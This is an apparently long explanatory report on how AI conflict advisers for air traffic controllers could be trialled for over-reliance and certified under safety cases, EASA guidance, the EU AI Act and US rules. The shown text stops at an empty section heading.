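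In the latest results, from November 2026, Procter and colleagues report that controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon at work often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. One complained that an agent had again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, which is the kind of planning the assessor had praised Hawk for in August 2025. Controllers may distrust even safe behaviour if it falls short of their standards, so a satisfactory grade from an assessor may not be enough to earn their trust.

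The examination also tests a different role from a conflict adviser's. Keane and colleagues place the project's agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3 because the agents select and carry out actions, whereas a conflict adviser is Level 1B. During the examination, no controller had to read Hawk's clearances, decide whether to trust them and pass them on. If an adviser used Hawk's rules, controllers would reject some of its advisories and delay others, and the program would have to handle the resulting traffic.

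The instructors also had nothing to do but watch. A controller who was also handling other aircraft would find a failure to ensure separation particularly hard to notice, because the predicted paths on the display stay safely apart.

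## Testing controllers and the tool together

Instructors' grades for a program and simulation estimates of how often its advice is unsafe do not predict how well a controller will do with that advice on the screen. Suppose a controller working alone resolves 95 per cent of conflicts well, and an adviser gives good advice for 97 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 92.15 per cent of conflicts and both are wrong in 0.15 per cent. In the other 7.7 per cent only one of them is right, and the outcome depends on whose solution the controller uses. With the same skill and the same tool, a controller who always chose the right solution in those conflicts would handle 99.85 per cent of all conflicts well, while one who always chose the wrong solution would handle only 92.15 per cent well, which is worse than working without the tool.

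### How a tool changes the controller's work

This calculation treats the controller's skill as fixed, but it may change when a machine takes over part of the job. In May 2015, NASA's Ames Research Center studied controllers resolving conflicts they did not have to find. Eight retired en-route controllers worked a simulated sector in which traffic peaked at 18 or 22 aircraft. In one condition, they looked for conflicts as they would today and pressed keys to mark each one. In the other, the radar screen hid all traffic until a conflict probe found a conflict, then showed every aircraft and highlighted the conflicting pair.

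Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, measured the time from detecting a conflict to issuing the clearance that resolved it. Controllers who had found the conflict themselves gave that clearance within 30 seconds in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent when the probe had found it. The gap was similar at both traffic levels. They suggest this is because controllers build up a picture of the traffic while they search, and then need less time to work out a solution.

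The result is fragile. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues used runs of 20 and 60 minutes, and in the 60-minute runs alone the figures were 53 and 51 per cent. The difference in mean times was in the opposite direction, at 68 seconds for conflicts found by controllers and 45 seconds for those found by the probe, although it was not quite significant. The timing was also imperfect. A controller who pressed the keys late appeared to respond faster, and the labels of the hidden traffic often overlapped when it reappeared.

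Screen recordings showed that controllers who were watching the traffic sometimes waited on purpose, to fit a clearance into a larger plan, so a quick response is not necessarily a better one. With the traffic hidden, they tended to fix each conflict as soon as it appeared. Mercer and colleagues connect this with the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

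In the longer runs, controllers reported less workload when the probe did the searching than when they did it themselves (1.7 against 2.5 on a six-point scale in normal traffic). They answered questions about the traffic with similar accuracy in both conditions, but took a second longer when the probe had done the searching. They scored 70 to 78 per cent, but the questions had yes-or-no answers, so a controller who knew only half of the answers and guessed the rest would score 75 per cent on average.

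The NASA controllers had no adviser, so the study could not include wrong advice or measure over-reliance. It is indirectly relevant to the example adviser because controllers may look for conflicts differently once a tool proposes the solutions, even though the adviser's definition requires them to keep looking as before. A trial with the tool is needed to find out whether their search changes.

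### Designing the trial

A trial of the example adviser could take each controller a week, with about five hours of simulated traffic a day.

| Stage | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The controller gets the same training as in service. | Familiarity with the tool |
| Day 2 | The controller works half the day with the tool and half without. Half of the controllers start without it. | Baseline |
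| Days 3 and 4 | All the advice is correct. | Time for trust to form |
| Day 5, first session | One advisory is unsafe. | First failure |
| Day 5, middle sessions | There are more unsafe advisories, and the tool misses one conflict. | Later failures |
| Day 5, last session | The tool stops with 18 aircraft in the sector. | Recovery |

The participants should hold a current licence, know the sector and have played no part in designing the tool. The baseline should be the equipment they use today, or the trial cannot show whether the tool improves on it. The workload has to be realistic too, with people playing the pilots and the neighbouring controllers. If the participants only have to judge advisories, the trial will underestimate how often controllers over-rely on the tool.

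At 10 advisories an hour, a controller sees about 125 from the second day to the end of the fourth. In service, the first unsafe advisory comes after an average of 1,000 advisories, so controllers will have had much longer to get used to good advice. The trial will probably therefore underestimate how many controllers accept an unsafe advisory.

It is better for the team to plant an error in the tool's input than on its display. If the tool is given too low a weight for a climbing jet, for example, the predicted path, the distance and the reason will all agree with the unsafe advice. Changing only the displayed text from "turn right" to "turn left" may leave the correct turn on the radar picture, and controllers will notice a mismatch that a real failure would not produce.

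Before the test, experienced controllers should confirm, without time pressure, that each planted advisory is unsafe and that a participant could tell this from the information available. If a danger area is missing from every display and briefing, accepting a turn through it is not over-reliance. Each unsafe advisory also needs a correct counterpart in a similar traffic scenario, rotated and renamed as in MUFASA, because a controller who rejects both may dislike that kind of turn rather than have recognised the danger.

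Participants should know that the tool can fail during the trial, but not when. The staff in the room should not know either, because their reactions could give an error away. EUROCONTROL (2003) compared automatic, collaborative and user-driven versions of CORA, its early conflict adviser, apparently with ten participants, and found no significant difference in how well controllers and the tool cooperated. Its slides list experimenter bias and "politically motivated" preferences among the possible explanations. Controllers may rate a tool according to whether they think their employer should buy it, so it helps to record what they do as well as what they say.

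The test in which controllers lose the tool comes last because it would make them more wary of the tool's advice. The team should compare each controller's recovery with the same person's work without the tool in equally busy traffic. This shows how well controllers cope with the interruption, but a week is too short to reveal any loss of skill.

### Measuring reliance

| Measure | How to obtain it | Mistake to avoid |
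|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct advice | Share of correct advisories that the controller turns into clearances | Counting mouse clicks, since a controller may cancel an advisory and then give the same clearance |
| Acceptance of unsafe advice | The same share for the planted errors | Merging it with the figure for correct advice |
| Time to notice an error | Time from the display of an unsafe advisory until the controller rejects or reverses it | Leaving out controllers who never notice |
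| Losses of separation | Number of losses, plus cases in which separation would fail if nobody gave another instruction | Including losses caused by the simulator or the people playing pilots |
| Workload | A rating every few minutes | Ignoring missed ratings |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the traffic during the run | Asking only about aircraft that the tool has highlighted |
| Recovery | Time from the loss of the tool until the controller has dealt with every conflict due in the next few minutes | Testing it only in light traffic |

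If a controller changes an advisory before passing it on, the team should check whether the change removed the danger. If the controller changes an unsafe 20-degree turn to an equally unsafe 15-degree turn, the advisory still counts as accepted.

The first two measures need to be kept separate because unsafe advisories are rare even in a trial. Suppose a group of controllers receives 1,000 advisories, of which 20 are unsafe.

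| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Unsafe advice | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |

The controllers accepted 80 per cent of the unsafe advice, though a developer might present their overall acceptance rate of 94.7 per cent as a sign of well-founded trust. At the example adviser's rate of one unsafe advisory in 1,000, the controllers would issue an unsafe clearance every 125 hours, compared with every 333 hours in the original estimate.

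The share of correct decisions is no better a measure. These controllers decided correctly on 935 of 1,000 advisories, accepting 931 correct ones and rejecting 4 unsafe ones, but they would have been right on 980 if they had accepted every advisory without checking.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general willingness to accept advice. It measures the ability as

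d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of unsafe advice accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the group in the table, d′ = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. Another group might accept 80 per cent of correct advice and 30 per cent of unsafe advice. Its overall acceptance is only 79 per cent, but its d′ is 1.37, so it is considerably better at telling the two apart. A designer who wanted to raise acceptance would prefer the first group's display, even though the second group's is safer.

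### How many controllers a trial needs

The original risk estimate assumed that controllers accept 30 per cent of unsafe advisories. To support that figure, a trial has to show that the true share is probably no higher. If none of n independent unsafe advisories is accepted, the 95 per cent upper bound p on acceptance comes from the same equation as in the simulation tests:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

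For nine advisories this gives 28.3 per cent, just below the limit, and for eight it gives 31.2 per cent. The shortcut 3/n is too rough here because it is accurate only when p is small.

Nine controllers is the minimum, but a good tool will often fail a trial that small. If controllers really accept 10 per cent of unsafe advice, the chance that none of the nine accepts it is only 39 per cent. A larger trial can allow some acceptances.

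| Acceptances allowed | Independent unsafe advisories needed for a bound below 30% | Chance of passing if true acceptance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 39% |
| 1 | 14 | 58% |
| 2 | 19 | 71% |
| 3 | 24 | 79% |

Showing three unsafe advisories to each of three controllers gives nine trials, but provides less evidence than nine independent trials. A controller who checks the first advisory carefully will probably check the others too, and one who has stopped checking may accept all three. With a correlation of 0.5 between one person's results, the nine trials are equivalent to about 4.5 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 49 per cent. If each controller either accepted all three advisories or rejected all three, there would be only three independent trials and the bound would be 63 per cent.

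The later trials also measure something different, because a controller who has noticed the first failure will be more suspicious of the next advisory. The team therefore needs nine controllers to observe nine first failures. Later failures can still show whether controllers become more careful and for how long, but the team should report them separately. It should also ask participants not to discuss the errors until everyone has finished, because a warning would spoil the test for the next group.

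The bound applies only to the kind of error and the traffic conditions tested in the trial. Testing four kinds of error as a first failure, each with its own bound below 30 per cent, would take at least 36 controllers. A team that can recruit only nine should probably plant the most dangerous plausible error in busy traffic.

A trial that misses the target can still be used to estimate risk. If 3 of 12 controllers accept the unsafe advisory, the best estimate of the acceptance rate is 25 per cent, with an upper bound of 53 per cent. At the upper bound, the estimated risk is one unsafe clearance about every 190 hours. The developer can then improve the display, reduce the number of unsafe advisories or run a larger trial.

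### The FAA's trial of 2013

Hah, Willems and colleagues tested a conflict resolution tool with 12 current controllers in a study for the FAA, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (2013). The controllers worked in pairs, with one controlling the traffic and the other, the radar associate, helping with planning and coordination. When either of them began to enter a clearance for an aircraft in conflict, the tool showed possible resolutions and highlighted the best. The study compared a baseline without advisories, advisories for the associate only, and advisories for both. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from a third of the sector's alert threshold to one and a half times it.

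The advisories made no significant difference to workload ratings or to aircraft's flight time and distance. Controllers caused eight losses of separation: four in the baseline, three when only the associate had advisories and one when both controllers did. This difference could be due to chance, because if the tool had no effect, the baseline would still have at least four of the eight losses about 26 per cent of the time. Four other losses involved errors by the people playing pilots, by the simulator or possibly by both, so evaluators have to examine each loss individually.

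The tool tested by Hah and colleagues gave some wrong advice, which they had not planned. American controllers normally put eastbound flights at odd levels and westbound flights at even ones, but the tool did not apply this rule. Controllers rejected the unsuitable levels and chose others, which took one of them about 20 extra seconds. They could therefore spot advice that broke a familiar rule, but a turn that follows every rule and relies on a wrong prediction would be much harder to catch.

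The report contains no acceptance rates for correct or incorrect advice, because the team had not yet analysed what controllers did with the resolutions. It does show that, at the main radar position, one controller opened the advisory menus 63 times per run and another only 5 times. Averages over many advisories can therefore mostly reflect the habits of a few people.

Limited training also makes the results hard to interpret. The controllers came from other centres and had one day to learn the airspace, a new data link and the tool. They thought they needed at least a week, and their workload ratings in busy traffic were still falling on the third day of testing. The baseline also included equipment that did not yet exist in real control rooms, so the trial could not compare the tool with current practice.

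Controllers missed 14.8 per cent of the prompts to rate their workload, and missed more as traffic increased. If the busiest controllers are the most likely to skip a rating, the average of the remaining ratings is too low in heavy traffic, when workload matters most.

### NASA's resolver on request

A NASA simulation in August 2012 recorded how often controllers accepted a tool's proposed conflict resolutions. Five current or recently retired front-line managers controlled traffic about 50 per cent above the normal level, with a version of Erzberger's resolver available on request. Homola, Morey and colleagues report in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment* that the controllers asked for its help in 22 per cent of conflicts. They accepted 118 (46 per cent) of the 258 resolutions they saw and considered.

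The controllers nevertheless rated their confidence in the resolver at 5.5 out of 7, and used it as often in the last runs as in the first. Convenience seems to explain some of the rejections. Controllers rejected 47 per cent of resolutions for aircraft that could receive them by data link, but 74 per cent of those they would have had to read out by radio. They also rejected more resolutions for aircraft that another sector was controlling. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes requested a resolution to see how it would affect the surrounding traffic, with no firm intention of using it.

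The low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of distrust, just as the 95 per cent acceptance in Westin and colleagues' small Swedish test was weak evidence of agreement. The 140 rejections could reflect any mix of sound judgement, under-reliance and curiosity, because the study describes no planted errors and nobody independently scored whether each resolution was good.

Controllers had tried the resolver in only two of the fifteen conflicts that ended in a loss of separation. In one there was less than a minute left, and in the other the resolver failed three times to find a solution. The tool did not cause either loss, but it failed to find a solution for about a fifth of all requests. A trial should therefore include conflicts that the tool cannot solve, to measure how much time controllers lose by waiting for it.

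### SESAR's JARVIS trial

The 2025 SESAR trial with eight experienced en-route controllers was part of the JARVIS project. According to ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university that hosted the trial, software played the pilots and handled coordination with neighbouring sectors. This makes the runs easier to repeat, but it removes radio misunderstandings and telephone calls, which compete for a controller's attention.

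A conventional tool from Airbus generates the possible manoeuvres, and the adviser ranks them by what controllers are likely to prefer, according to an account of the second session, on 24 to 28 March (ENAC, 2025). If all the options are safe, a poor ranking wastes only time or fuel. An unsafe option can come first only if the conventional tool has made a mistake, so a test of over-reliance would have to introduce errors into that tool's output. Controllers also had the Airbus tool in the baseline, where it could assess alternative clearances, so the comparison shows what the ranking adds but not how the whole system compares with a controller working unaided.

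The ranking was learned from about 1,500 simulated conflicts, according to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024). Around 40 people, including students, had worked through them, so some of the learned preferences may be those of people who were not yet qualified.

None of the public descriptions mentions planted errors. Even if all eight controllers had each seen one and rejected it, the upper bound on acceptance would be 31 per cent. ENAC promised results by the end of 2025, but the project does not appear to have published them. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project aimed to bring the assistant only to technology readiness level 4 on a scale of 9, well short of readiness for service.

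Another SESAR trial at the same university in June 2025 involved HYPERSOLVER, the project behind Chen and colleagues' program. ENAC (2025) reports that the trial used questionnaires to assess controllers' awareness, workload and trust. The answers can help explain controllers' behaviour but cannot replace acceptance rates.

### SESAR's human performance assessment

A trial can resolve only some of the questions about whether people can work safely with a tool. Assessors can use SESAR's human performance assessment to organise the others. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) explains that the assessment covers four areas and divides each into detailed, measurable requirements. This produces a structured argument that records where the design follows human-factors principles, where it does not, and where a principle does not apply. For the example adviser, the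 assessment might include these questions.

| Area | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Do controllers keep looking for conflicts themselves? | How many conflicts they find when the tool misses them |
| Human-machine interface | Can they see that a turn leads towards a third aircraft? | Acceptance of planted errors |
| Teams and communication | Does a second controller check the advice independently? | Acceptance by pairs compared with individuals |
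| Transition to operations | How much training do controllers need? | The point at which workload and errors stop falling |

Such a list makes it harder to overlook a subject, but somebody still has to set the pass marks. "Controllers can detect errors" becomes a real requirement only when it includes a figure (such as the 30 per cent limit), the traffic in which that figure applies and the confidence needed.

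The 2025 paper proposes a larger set of 165 requirements for AI systems, in eight areas that range from human-centred design to organisational readiness. It arranges the work by stage of development. Developers first decide who is in charge, then how the person will understand what the AI is doing, and later test prototypes in realistic simulations with operational users. Training, staffing and acceptance become the main concerns before the system enters service. This order is sensible because developers who discover in a late trial that the task is badly divided between the person and the AI can do little except add training.

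Design teams have tried the requirements on three prototypes, none of which is a conflict adviser. One helps a startled pilot recover, another helps a crew choose an alternative airport, and the third takes over routine tasks from a remote tower controller. The paper concludes that the teams found the approach acceptable and that it suits different stages of design. These trials tested whether designers can use the requirements, and do not show that the resulting systems are safer.

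According to the paper, researchers have no good model of when a particular kind of AI will fail, or of how people and AI fail together, and complacency is hard to predict from a design. The paper suggests simulations that last for months instead of days. But the example adviser takes an average of 100 hours in service to produce an unsafe advisory. Giving each of nine controllers that long with it would take 900 hours of their time, which is a lot for a centre that needs them on shift.

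Even a long simulation cannot reproduce the legal risk controllers face at work. After an accident, a court might ask a controller why they followed faulty advice or ignored correct advice. Neither choice has legal consequences in a simulation, so controllers may accept the tool's advice more or less often once they are responsible for real aircraft.

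## Building the safety case and meeting regulators' requirements

A safety case is the document in which a developer combines the evidence about a tool to show that its risk is acceptable. Suppose that 24 controllers have tried the example adviser and 3 of them accepted the first planted error. This result alone does not justify putting the tool into service, because the developer also needs to know how often the advice is unsafe and how controllers cope when the tool stops.

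### A short safety case for the example adviser

A safety case starts with a claim, which is a statement that could turn out to be false. Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by a test result, proof or record. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are whatever is taken for granted in that reasoning. Many engineers draw the whole structure as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation.

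The top claim for the example is that the adviser is acceptably safe in its operating domain. To make this testable, the developer defines "acceptably safe" to mean that its advice leads to at most 0.003 unsafe clearances an hour, and that controllers do no worse than before when the adviser misses a conflict or stops.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
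| At most one advisory in 1,000 is unsafe. | No more than 12 failures in 20,000 independent simulated advisories | The simulated traffic resembles the real sector. | Recorded jets climb more slowly than any in the simulation. |
| Controllers accept at most 30 per cent of unsafe advisories. | No more than 3 of 24 controllers accept their first planted error. | Real errors are no harder to spot than the planted one. | Controllers accept another type of error far more often. |
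| Controllers find the conflicts that the tool misses as often as they did before. | A comparison of the same controllers with and without the tool | Their way of searching does not change after the trial. | They search less after six months of use. |
| Controllers can manage 18 aircraft when the tool stops. | The red banner appears in every fault test, and controllers recover safely in the trial. | They keep their manual skill. | Their results in practice without the tool get worse. |

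The first two sub-claims give the target rate, because 10 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.003. But each comes from a 95 per cent upper bound, so each has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could therefore be 10 per cent, and the developer can claim the combined rate with only 90 per cent confidence. Raising this to 95 per cent would require a 97.5 per cent bound on each. The smallest possible tests, with no failures allowed, would then grow from about 3,000 advisories to 3,700 and from 9 controllers to 11.

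### When "the human decides" replaces the trial

The second sub-claim fails if a developer skips the trial and instead writes that the controller checks every advisory and makes the decision. That statement correctly describes the controller's authority under the tool's definition, but it provides no evidence of how often controllers catch errors.

A wrong assumption about how often controllers accept unsafe advice can also undermine the first sub-claim. Suppose the developer assumes that they accept only 1 per cent of it. At 10 advisories an hour, the target of 0.003 unsafe clearances an hour would then allow 3 per cent of advisories to be unsafe, since 10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.003. If controllers in fact accept 80 per cent, they issue 10 × 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.24 unsafe clearances an hour, or about one every four hours. The simulation results would still be correct, but the developer would have tested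 the algorithm against a limit 80 times too loose.

The third and fourth sub-claims fail in the same way if their only support is that controllers are responsible for separation. Controllers had that responsibility before the tool was introduced, so it does not show that they maintain separation as well with the tool as they did without it.

Regulators can make a similar assumption. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) includes a review by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) of a digital assistant for en-route control. The CAA notes that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for advisory tools that forecast traffic complexity, and that operations manuals already make named staff accountable for decisions. Certification becomes more of a priority once a tool goes beyond advice. The CAA also warns of automation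 bias under high workload, so it evidently does not think that accountability solves the problem.

### AMLAS

The example adviser uses machine learning to predict each aircraft's path. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

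| Stage | Work on the adviser's path predictor |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the predictor's role and the safety requirements that it must help to meet. |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits on its errors, including errors with old or noisy data. |
| 3. Data | Show that the flight records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. |
| 4. Learning | Record how the team chose and trained the model, and why. |
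| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that the people who trained it have not seen. |
| 6. Deployment | Check it inside the complete tool, and plan for wrong outputs. |

The second stage is often the hardest, because nobody can train a model to be "safe". In the earlier design, a checker that requires a predicted distance of 8 NM guarantees a true distance of 5 NM if every aircraft stays within 1.5 NM of its predicted position. Suppose each of 18 aircraft breaks that limit with probability q. The chance that at least one breaks it is at most 18q, so keeping q below one in 18,000 keeps that chance below one in 1,000. This requirement on q is stricter than necessary, since most errors would involve aircraft far from the one that turns. But the team can test it, and can relax it with a better analysis of which errors matter.

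AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the complete system, so it helps mainly with the first sub-claim. A team could complete all six stages properly without learning whether controllers notice a bad turn.

### Confirmation bias in safety cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, makes this criticism and recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

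The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that they missed the hazards that led to the fire.

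Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay in how people did the work. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the documents but making them shorter, calling them "risk cases" and having people who know the aircraft write them. A written argument also gives reviewers reasoning to challenge, whereas test reports alone can hide the same bias.

That reply is convincing only if somebody has the time, access and independence to challenge the argument. To help with this, the last column of the example's table lists findings to look for. Whoever writes the safety case should fill in that column before seeing the results, and a reviewer who gains nothing from the tool's approval should look for those findings. It is hard to tell whether safety cases reduce accidents overall, because industries that adopt them usually change other practices at the same time.

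### The legal status of EASA's documents

None of EASA's three main documents on AI is binding law. Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, is the basis for the other two. EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval, but applicants can use it to prepare while no formal rules exist.

The second document is EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the consultation was to last three months, that the proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2, and that a second notice was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. That step matters most for a conflict adviser, because EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences among those it affects. EASA did not mention a second notice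 in its September 2026 account of its recent work.

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, so later changes should come through rulemaking.

For now, an AI adviser falls under the general law on air traffic systems. Regulation 2017/373 requires a provider that changes its system to assess the safety of the equipment, procedures and people involved. According to the SafeTeam review, the provider would validate and approve such an assistant under its own safety management system. EU rules from 2023 added certificates and declarations for ground equipment, and an adviser that supports separation would probably need a certificate from EASA.

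EASA acknowledges that Regulation 2017/373 does not require human factors to be considered in equipment design. The provider must assess how a change to the human element affects safety, but the assessment need not include a human-factors study. EASA suggests using existing methods, such as SESAR's human performance assessment.

### What Issue 02 asks for

Issue 02 contains more than a hundred numbered objectives. These are among the most relevant to the example adviser.

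| Objective | What the applicant should do | Possible evidence for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| ET-02 | Ensure that the system bears no risk of creating over-reliance | Acceptance of planted errors |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk that users lose skills, and train them against it | Regular practice without the tool, with a test at the end |
| EXP-12 | Give explanations that let the user judge whether the advice is appropriate | Better detection of errors with the explanation than without it |
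| EXP-16 | Let the user request more detail | A "Why?" button |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid | A comparison of the displayed reason with the calculation |
| EXP-19 | Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Tests of the red banner |
| DM-06 | Keep separate data for training, for tuning and for the final test | Whole days of traffic that the developers never see |
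| LM-04 and LM-14 | State limits on the model's error on new data, then check them | A test on unfamiliar traffic |
| LM-13 | Verify the model in adverse conditions | Old radar positions and wrong winds |
| SRM-01 | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection | A separate checker that blocks unsafe turns |

The learning-assurance objectives follow what EASA calls a W-shaped process. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V in the middle. The team first prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it, then turns it into working software and verifies it again. The second check is necessary because compressing a model or moving it to different hardware can change its output.

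The objective on over-reliance is the strictest in its wording and the least clear in practice. If training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, no adviser can pose "no risk" of over-reliance. EASA's explanation is more realistic. It accepts reliance and treats it as over-reliance only when the user is unable to oversee the system. Tests should therefore verify that users can oversee it, but a controller who is able to check an advisory may still not do so when busy. A test that asks controllers to look for errors would satisfy the wording without showing whether they check advisories unprompted, which a trial with unannounced errors would measure.

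The display should keep the facts needed for a check, such as the predicted distance and the aircraft included, however much the controller trusts the tool. EASA suggests that users who trust a system might accept less detail and that those with little trust might want more. This advice also calls for caution, because a controller who trusts the tool completely is the one most likely to miss its errors.

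### How the objectives scale

How much of this an applicant has to do depends on the AI level and the criticality of the software. At Level 1A, existing guidance on interfaces is enough. Level 1B adds the principles on explanation, and Level 2 adds objectives on teamwork, communication and the handling of users' errors. A conflict adviser is Level 1B, so most of the Level 2 objectives don't apply to it, even though the main danger is that a user acts on wrong advice. Developers would do well to use those objectives anyway.

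The classification is also open to question, because elsewhere in Issue 02 EASA gives "conflict detection and resolution" as an example of Level 2A. EASA presumably means a system that carries out the resolution as well as suggesting it, but a developer should settle the classification with the authority early.

Air traffic software has a software assurance level (SWAL) from 1, the most demanding, to 4, depending on how critical it is. At higher levels an applicant may have to meet an objective with independent checking, while at lower levels some objectives are at the applicant's discretion. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only at SWAL 3 and 4, and unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only at SWAL 4. EASA says this is because there is little operational experience with the guidance and because some methods of showing compliance for the most critical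 uses do not exist yet.

An untested assumption about the controller can also do harm here. Teams commonly set the assurance level according to how serious the effect of a software failure would be and how likely the failure is to cause that effect. If they assume that controllers catch nearly all wrong advice, the predictor might need only SWAL 3, which EASA would consider. If a trial shows that controllers accept most of the wrong advice, the same predictor might need SWAL 2, which EASA would not accept for now.

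Under Issue 02, applicants cannot reduce the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. Issue 03 may relax this. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, EASA proposes a one-level reduction for AI that has been shown to make operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures.

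The idea is reasonable, since a tool that prevents more accidents than it causes should not face a harder route than one that prevents none. It also makes the human trial more important, because the net benefit depends on how often controllers accept unsafe advice. In the earlier estimate, unaided controllers mishandle one conflict in 1,000 and the adviser averts half of those errors, which prevents 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005 unsafe clearances an hour. If controllers accept 30 per cent of its unsafe advice, the adviser causes 0.003 an hour and the developer can claim a net benefit, but at 80 per cent it causes 0.008 and makes the sector less safe.

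### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article names this bias as a particular concern with systems that, like a conflict adviser, give recommendations for people to decide on.

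However, being aware of over-reliance is only a weak protection against it. The physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues had learned to judge AI output critically, but those who received erroneous advice still did worse. A provider could arguably comply with this part of Article 14 through a training module and a warning in the manual, but neither would support the claim that controllers accept at most 30 per cent of unsafe advice.

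Article 14 affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules for air traffic systems. The obligation falls on the rule-makers, and "take into account" leaves them room to adapt the text. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to those requirements.

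A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and a new date of 2 December 2027 for the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The changes for aviation are small. They aim to make the high-risk requirements apply consistently across civil aviation, according to a European Parliament (2026) briefing. The developer of a conflict adviser cannot tell from the 2027 date when to comply, because that depends on aviation rules still to come.

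### The United States

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States, so much of the assurance of an AI adviser for controllers there would take place inside one agency. A separate FAA office oversees the safety of the part that runs air traffic control.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets a direction but does not create requirements. It favours working within existing aviation rules, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which changes in service. Conventional approval depends on the version in use being the same one that was tested, so it suits learned AI much better than learning AI.

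A change to the air traffic system must go through safety risk management. A panel describes the system, identifies hazards, rates each by severity and likelihood, assesses whether the risk is acceptable and decides how to treat it. A high risk needs further controls before the change can go ahead. For an AI adviser, one hazard would be that a controller issues an unsafe clearance on the tool's advice. The panel's estimate of how likely this is would depend heavily on how often it expected controllers to catch the tool's errors, and the process does not itself produce that figure.

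Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, such as traffic control, meets this definition. AI can be high-impact even if a person remains in charge of the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where appropriate. They had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using AI that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. SMART, the FAA's new planning tool, is an early test of how these requirements work in air traffic management.

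The memorandum is broader than the FAA's process but less precise. It requires testing under realistic conditions but sets no limit on how many unsafe recommendations an operator may accept.

### An industry standard for learned systems

Regulators usually leave the technical detail to standards bodies. For software on board aircraft, the established standard is DO-178C, under which developers must trace each requirement to code and tests. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have been writing a counterpart for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

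Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe the work as of 2024 in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*. The group had examined the gaps in existing standards and was concentrating on models that learn before deployment and then stay fixed. The standard was unfinished then, and it is unclear whether the two bodies have since published it. Until they do, applicants have to agree much of the method with the authority case by case.

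Even a finished standard would cover only part of an adviser's safety case. Lanzi and colleagues note that the standards work focuses on assurance levels for technical systems, which helps with the first sub-claim in the example but does little for the other three.

### Can existing software assurance cover learned systems?

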